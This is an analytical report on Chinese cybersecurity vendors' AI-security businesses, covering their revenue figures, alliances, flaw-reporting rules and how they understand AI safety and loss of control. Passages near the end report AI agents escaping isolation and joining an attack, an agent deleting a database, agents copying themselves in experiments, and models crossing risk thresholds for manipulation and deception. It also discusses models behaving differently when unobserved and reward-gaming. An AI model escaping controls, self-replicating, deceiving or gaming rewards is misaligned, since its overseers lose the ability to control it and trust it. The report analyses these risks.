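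Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report a flaw in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. The same rules forbid giving details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation or person other than the product's maker. Researchers including Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese hacking at ETH Zurich, worry that the state can learn about flaws before anyone has repaired them and use them in its own attacks.

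The two-day duty falls on the maker of a product, not on whoever finds the flaw. But if 360 tells a Chinese software company about a flaw, that company has to tell the ministry. Automated searching makes the concern more serious because it can find flaws much faster than engineers can repair them. A longer queue for repairs gives the ministry more time with information that ordinary users lack.

These flaws are also a business opportunity for the vendors. Venustech told investors that Mythos had changed the number of flaws so much that customers would have to adjust their budgets. It expects managing and repairing them to require large, complicated projects. In July, NSFOCUS released AI-PTS 2.0, which uses frontier models for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a customer's systems). The company said in its half-year press release that the system already had several customers.

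### Orders and revenue

The companies' sales figures are harder to compare than their products. Orders are the value of contracts signed in a period, while revenue is what a company records as it delivers the work. The last column of the table compares each company's AI orders with its total revenue over the same months. This shows the scale of the orders, not the share of revenue that came from AI.

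| Company | AI figure for 2026 | Period | Total revenue in the period | Orders relative to revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFOCUS | 117 million yuan of AI-security orders | January to June | 813 million yuan | 14.4% |
| Qi An Xin | Over 50 million yuan of orders for AI products | January to September | 2,266 million yuan | About 2.2% |
| Venustech | Model-firewall revenue up 238.15% | January to June | 1,235 million yuan | Cannot be calculated |

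NSFOCUS's lead over Qi An Xin in orders, almost 20 million yuan a month against less than 6 million, may partly reflect differences in what the companies count. NSFOCUS's total of 117 million yuan covers both Fengyunwei and Qingfengwei. One customer, a national cybersecurity regulator, bought Fengyunwei together with ISOP, NSFOCUS's security operations platform. If NSFOCUS counts the whole of such a contract as AI security, some of the total is for a product it would have sold anyway.

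Qi An Xin's AI orders rose 223% in a year, according to 每日经济新闻's *AI订单量大增223%、出海暴涨139%！奇安信2026年前三季营收22.66亿元* (2026). These orders, too, were mostly for products that use AI for security. More than 35 million yuan was for AISOC, its AI product for security operations centres, which leaves roughly 15 million for everything else, including products that protect models and agents.

证券时报 reported a growth rate that puts Venustech's model-firewall revenue at about 3.4 times its level a year earlier. Without the starting figure, the amount is unclear, and revenue could have grown from 1 million yuan to 3.4 million or from 20 million to 68 million. The company told investors in October that MAF had reached some scale but that the overall market was still not large enough.

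Topsec, a rival outside the five, earned 12 million yuan from protecting AI and 85 million from security products that use AI in the third quarter of 2026, out of total revenue of 305 million, according to CFi.CN. AI security therefore accounted for 4% of its revenue if the term covers only protecting AI, or 32% if it covers both categories. Ranking the other companies would require the same split from each of them.

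NSFOCUS has described its AI business in two quite different ways. In its half-year report, published in August, the company said the business had moved from technical validation to large-scale commercial use. In early December its share price outpaced the market by 30.36 percentage points over two days, according to 金融界's *绿盟科技两日收盘涨幅偏离值累计30.36%，公告称AI安全业务尚处起步阶段* (2026), so the company had to issue a notice about unusual trading. In that notice, dated 2 December, it said the same business was still going through commercial validation, with a small share of revenue and no major effect on current results. It also warned investors about speculation in fashionable concepts.

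Both documents suited their purposes, since a half-year report partly promotes the company and a notice about unusual trading partly protects it from shareholder complaints. The figures can be partly reconciled. If all 117 million yuan had become revenue by June, it would have been a seventh of total revenue, which few people would call small. So much of it had probably not become revenue yet, or the notice used a narrower definition. Outsiders cannot tell which, because NSFOCUS does not report AI revenue separately.

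Slow conversion of orders into revenue is at least plausible. Telecoms operators account for about 40% of NSFOCUS's AI-security business, and their AI-security orders more than quadrupled in the first half. The press release also says that delayed investment and stronger competition made telecoms orders harder to convert. The December notice similarly says that results depend on how long projects take and when customers accept the work.

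AI has not yet turned around any of these companies' finances. NSFOCUS's revenue for the first nine months grew 1.41% to 1.298 billion yuan, and its net loss narrowed slightly to 183 million yuan. In the third quarter, however, its loss more than doubled, from 25 million to 54 million yuan. Qi An Xin's nine-month revenue fell by a fifth, or about 570 million yuan, which is more than ten times the value of its AI orders. It lost 1.169 billion yuan and attributed the change in its results mainly to lower gains on financial assets, according to 第一财经's *奇安信：前三季度净利润亏损11.69亿元* (2026). Venustech did better, with revenue up 12% and a profit of 38 million yuan, but in its third-quarter report it attributed much of the improvement to business with China Mobile and to cost cuts.

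Investors are mostly counting on results in later years. *绿盟科技AI安全加速落地 智慧安全4.0驱动盈利拐点* (中财网, 2026) summarises a broker's note that emphasises a report by the research firm Gartner. The report names NSFOCUS as a sample vendor for 11 technologies, or 55% of those covered. Like IDC's list of recommended vendors, this count measures the breadth of NSFOCUS's range.

IDC expects China's AI-security market to grow by more than 50% a year for five years, reaching 34 billion yuan by 2030. Growth of exactly 50% a year would imply a market of about 4.5 billion yuan in 2025 and 6.7 billion in 2026, while faster growth would imply smaller figures for both years. If NSFOCUS signed as many AI-security orders in the second half of 2026 as in the first, its total for the year would be 234 million yuan, about 3.5% of the 6.7 billion. The same share in 2030 would be worth about 1.2 billion yuan, nearly half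 of the company's entire revenue in 2025. This assumes that IDC and NSFOCUS define AI security the same way, which the example of Topsec gives good reason to doubt.

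## Alliances, standards and what the industry means by AI safety

Since late 2024, Chinese companies and government bodies have made pledges and set up alliances and shared databases for AI *anquan*. Model developers and research institutes dominate the earlier initiatives, which partly concern the behaviour of advanced models. Security vendors appear mostly in those from 2026, nearly all of which concern software flaws.

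### From pledges to flaw databases

The AI Industry Alliance of China published its AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) runs the alliance's secretariat. The first 17 companies to sign included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu. Signatories promise to make a team responsible for safety, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and support research on the risks of the most advanced systems. The pledge is voluntary. Unlike the commitments that 16 AI companies made in Seoul seven months earlier, it doesn't include a promise to define a level of danger at which signatories would stop developing a model.

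The China AI Safety and Development Association followed in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. It is a network of universities, research institutes and state think tanks, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. It represents China in talks with other countries' AI safety institutes. None of the five security firms was a founder.

The vendors play a bigger part in the work of CNNVD, one of China's national databases of software flaws. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Centre runs CNNVD, and Western researchers have long linked the centre to the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. In April 2026 CNNVD opened a separate database, the AIVD, for flaws in AI systems. In July it founded an AI Security Vulnerability Governance Alliance, with Venustech among the first members, according to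 ITBear's *启明星辰成人工智能安全漏洞治理联盟首批成员* (2026). Members promise to follow rules for finding, reporting, handling and disclosing flaws.

On 22 September CNNVD named the AIVD's first technical support units. Venustech was among them, and 新浪财经's *360首批入选国家人工智能安全漏洞库优秀技术支撑单位* (2026) reported that 360 was too. Venustech's notice describes its work as reporting and verifying flaws, judging how serious they are and helping in emergencies.

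The industry ministry has its own security flaw platform, the NVDB, which also covers AI products, according to 中华网's *聚铭网络成功入选工信部NVDB通用网络产品安全漏洞专业库技术支撑单位* (2026). In November 2026, 18 platforms that collect flaws from researchers, including Qi An Xin's Butian, signed a code of conduct with the NVDB, 第一财经's *首批18家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026) reported. The code covers registration, user management and every step from collecting a flaw to publishing it.

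These arrangements add to the worry that the state can learn about flaws before anyone repairs them, because an AIVD support unit's role includes reporting flaws, which may be in other companies' products. In September 360 said that Tulongfeng had found previously unknown flaws in Windows and Office, and valuable ones in OpenClaw and OpenAI's Codex, according to 财经网's *周鸿祎亮相全球公共安全合作论坛* (2026). Sharing these flaws with a state database protects users only if the products' makers also hear about them promptly. Neither Venustech's notice nor 360's publicity explains how the makers are told.

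### 360's coalition

360 announced the Shield of Bedrock (磐石之盾) on 24 June 2026, at the conference where it launched Tulongfeng. 环球网's *防新型网络攻击，中国启动“磐石之盾”* (2026) likened it to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets selected companies use Mythos to find and fix flaws. 360 offers its tools first to operators of critical infrastructure and to makers of Chinese alternatives to foreign hardware and software.

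None of 360's four rivals is among the ten initial members that 财经网 named. Those were the chip designers Hygon, Phytium and Biren, the operating-system makers UnionTech and Kylin, the software companies Kingdee, Dameng and Baolande, China Mobile's cloud business, and Hillstone, a smaller security vendor. The list ends with "and others", so a rival could have joined without being named, but 360 would have had strong reason to advertise that. Venustech has an indirect link through China Mobile.

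The rivals' absence is easy to understand. NSFOCUS sells its own AI system for penetration testing, so joining would mean endorsing a competitor's product. Hillstone is a member, which suggests that 360 did not exclude security vendors on principle.

A regional group for the Yangtze Delta followed on 19 July. 环球网's *“磐石之盾”落地长三角，360联合13家单位共建AI安全共同体* (2026) listed all 14 members, and again none of the four rivals was among them. Apart from 360, the members include two hospitals, a bank, an insurer, a payments company, the clothing maker Youngor and the Communist Party's internet office in the city of Tongling. They signed a joint statement and agreed to cooperate on finding risks, sharing warnings and handling emergencies. 360 gives the other members a support channel, closed-door briefings and access to Tulongfeng.

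This looks more like a group of customers than an industry alliance. Its value to them depends largely on Tulongfeng. One measure of that value comes from 财经网, which reported that regulators had confirmed 105 of the 3,432 flaws 360 counted in June, or about 3%. Many of the others may have been waiting for review, but the confirmed number is a better guide to what a hospital would get than the total, which 360 put at over 10,000 by September.

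### TC260's framework and loss of control

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework covers much more than software flaws. It is guidance and does not include the numerical tests that public chatbots have to pass. TC260 released the first version on 9 September 2024 to put China's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice, according to SESEC's English edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024).

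Version 1.0 divided risks into those that come from the technology itself and those that come from its use. In the first group, Asia Growth Partners' *AI Safety Governance Framework* lists poor explainability, bias, tampering and adversarial attacks, along with weaknesses in data, computing infrastructure and supply chains. TC260 sorted the second group into network, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. The ethical risks included the possibility that a future AI would acquire resources on its own, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans.

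Version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025. Research organisations and leading companies helped to draft it, according to *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025). In this version, TC260 added a third group of risks, covering AI's wider effects on society. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI, alongside the Party's continuing focus on information content. Venustech divides AI risks into three classes in much the same way.

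TC260 released version 3.0 in September 2026. It updated the risk classes and adjusted the countermeasures but kept the basic approach of classifying risks and matching technical and governance measures to them, according to 证券时报's *多家上市公司深度布局AI安全赛道* (2026). The vendors' products cover the main risks unevenly:

| Risk | What the vendors sell for it |
|---|---|
| Attacks on a model, tampering and backdoors | Red-team tests, file scans and model firewalls |
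| Leaks of personal or secret data | Filters on prompts and answers |
| Flaws in software and the supply chain | Component scans and flaw-hunting agents |
| Forbidden or false content | Question banks, word lists and filters |
| Bias | Questions about discrimination, as part of content tests |
| Poor explainability | Records of an agent's actions, but no explanation of the model's reasoning |
| Loss of human control | Limits on permissions, monitoring and ways to block an agent |

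How far the products protect against loss of control (*shikong*, 失控) depends on what the term means. Tsinghua University's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI. It distinguishes two senses of the term. In the first, a machine fails to follow set rules or human wishes. In the second, people lose the ability to direct and manage the machine. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database fits the first sense, and a vendor's product could have contained it. The second sense also covers a system that works around its controls, which may include the vendor's product.

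钛媒体's *全球AI大厂呼吁前沿模型“限速”，360：建议引入独立第三方攻防* reports that in 2026 about 1,200 agents at OpenAI that were supposed to be isolated cooperated unexpectedly, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Security vendors sell this kind of isolation. Stronger isolation might have held, but a vendor can find out only by testing it against capable agents that are trying to get through. NSFOCUS does at least count sandbox escape among its three groups of agent risks.

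### What the firms test for and warn about

NSFOCUS says AI-SCAN tests for forbidden content, backdoors, software flaws and seven classes of attack, including inversion attacks, which try to reconstruct private training data from a model's output. The company also advertises coverage of "ethical alignment" but describes no separate test for it. In AI safety research, alignment usually means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend. A model could pass all of AI-SCAN's checks and still behave differently when it detected that nobody was testing it.

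360's lists are similar. Zhou Hongyi told a forum in September 2026 that AI threatens network security in three ways: it finds flaws automatically, uses them to attack networks, and breaks the rules, permissions and limits people set for it. He connected the third with loss of control. Earlier that month he had called for secure models, reliable content, and agents that people can audit, interrupt and block, as 第一财经 reported.

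Zhou has also gone beyond ordinary security language, calling loss of control over AI inevitable in an October interview, 钛媒体's *周鸿祎谈AI* (2026). A month earlier, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had called for a worldwide slowdown in frontier AI. According to 证券时报, 360 replied that slowing down would only buy time and that independent third parties should test models by attacking them.

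360 is right that developers have reasons to go easy on their own models, but the remedy it proposed is close to what it sells. It suggested assessing agents before they act, intercepting them while they act and auditing them afterwards. If loss of control really is unavoidable, these measures may not be enough.

When NSFOCUS launched AI-DR on 12 October 2026, it said that businesses used to concentrate on controlling models' output and now have to restrict agents' actions, according to 金融界. This takes NSFOCUS well beyond content compliance, but the new work is still security, mostly access control and monitoring.

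The same article says agents can worsen four design weaknesses in language models. Models have trouble separating instructions from data, invent facts, forget context and may optimise for the wrong objective. It adds that better models alone are unlikely to remove these weaknesses completely. 金融界 generated the article with AI, so the wording may not be NSFOCUS's, but the view probably is, because the passage directly follows remarks by the company's product manager.

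Misaligned objectives, a central problem in AI safety research, can make an agent misbehave without any attacker. For example, an agent rewarded for closing security alerts quickly may learn to close them without investigating. NSFOCUS's general answer is to put controls around the agent, which makes sense because a limit on permissions blocks a forbidden action whatever the cause. Some AI safety researchers call a similar approach "AI control". But the agent in this example is allowed to close alerts, so the limit would not stop it. Somebody would have to notice that the reward was wrong and change it.

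### Chinese rules or the security trade?

Chinese law and language could explain why the firms see AI safety this way. NSFOCUS puts compliance first when it describes how to protect models, and its customers need to test for the 31 risks in the national standard. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a company can also present a firewall as a contribution to AI safety without stretching the word.

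However, TC260 has included loss of control in its framework since 2024 and AI-SCAN still has no test for it, so its developer doesn't seem to be simply copying the official list of risks. More likely, vendors test for the risks that somebody checks, and the filing process covers the 31 risks but not deception or self-copying.

Another possibility is that security vendors everywhere sell what they can control. 未来智库's *AI 安全开辟网安增量市场* (2026), a research note for investors, assigns alignment, tests for dangerous abilities and research on deception and loss of control mainly to model developers, who have the model's weights, training process and internal experimental results. Security vendors have access to the customer's systems instead. In the note's example, a finance agent reads invoices, checks contracts, and proposes and submits payments. Each step needs different access, and the customer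 sets the rules about who may approve a payment, whichever model the agent uses.

American products fit this explanation well. Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS includes a runtime firewall, model security and red-team testing, and also covers agents, according to 未来智库. NSFOCUS's AI-UTM, AI-SCAN and AI-DR do roughly the same jobs. Like AI-UTM, Cloudflare's Firewall for AI checks traffic in front of a model. It looks for personal data, prompt injection and unsafe content. Neither American product aligns a model. Both closely resemble NSFOCUS's products, even though English has separate words for safety and security and neither company built its product around China's filing rules.

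They look for different content. Cloudflare has used Llama Guard, an open model from Meta, to recognise unsafe prompts. Llama Guard's categories include hate, violent crime and sexual content, which overlap with the Chinese list, but it has none for subversion of state power. It also has a category for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which are not a separate item among the 31 Chinese risks. Chinese regulation therefore explains much of what the filters look for and some of the early demand, but the security trade better explains the products' design and the lack of alignment work.

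This division of labour may change. 未来智库 expects that if AI plays a larger part in developing AI, companies will need an emergency stop and controls outside the model on code changes, training runs, computing power and deployment. Security vendors could sell all of these to the developers and so protect against loss of control in the stronger sense, though they would still depend on the developers for access.

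### Chinese work on frontier risks

Several Chinese research institutes work on alignment, so Chinese law and language do not explain why the industry neglects it. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that developers should not let a model cross.

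An accompanying study tested models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, deception, self-copying, uncontrolled AI research and collusion between agents. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for manipulation, and some reasoning models did so for deception or self-copying. The models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. But apart from cyberattacks, the security vendors' tests leave out most of these risks.

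In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University built agents on a Meta model and an Alibaba model and instructed each to create a separate running copy of itself. The agent built on Meta's model succeeded in 50% of trials, and the one built on Alibaba's in 90%. CAICT, which works closely with industry, also treats AI safety as more than an extension of cybersecurity. In its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), it argued that AI risks take more varied forms than network and data security risks, are harder to test for, and are poorly suited to traditional management methods.

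Research institutes did much of this work, so it is weak evidence of what commercial developers do before they release a model. But it does show that the vendors' view of AI safety is not the only one in China. On 19 July 2026, 360 launched its Yangtze Delta group at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The same day, another forum at the conference discussed how to monitor frontier risks and how to respond in an emergency if agents escape control.
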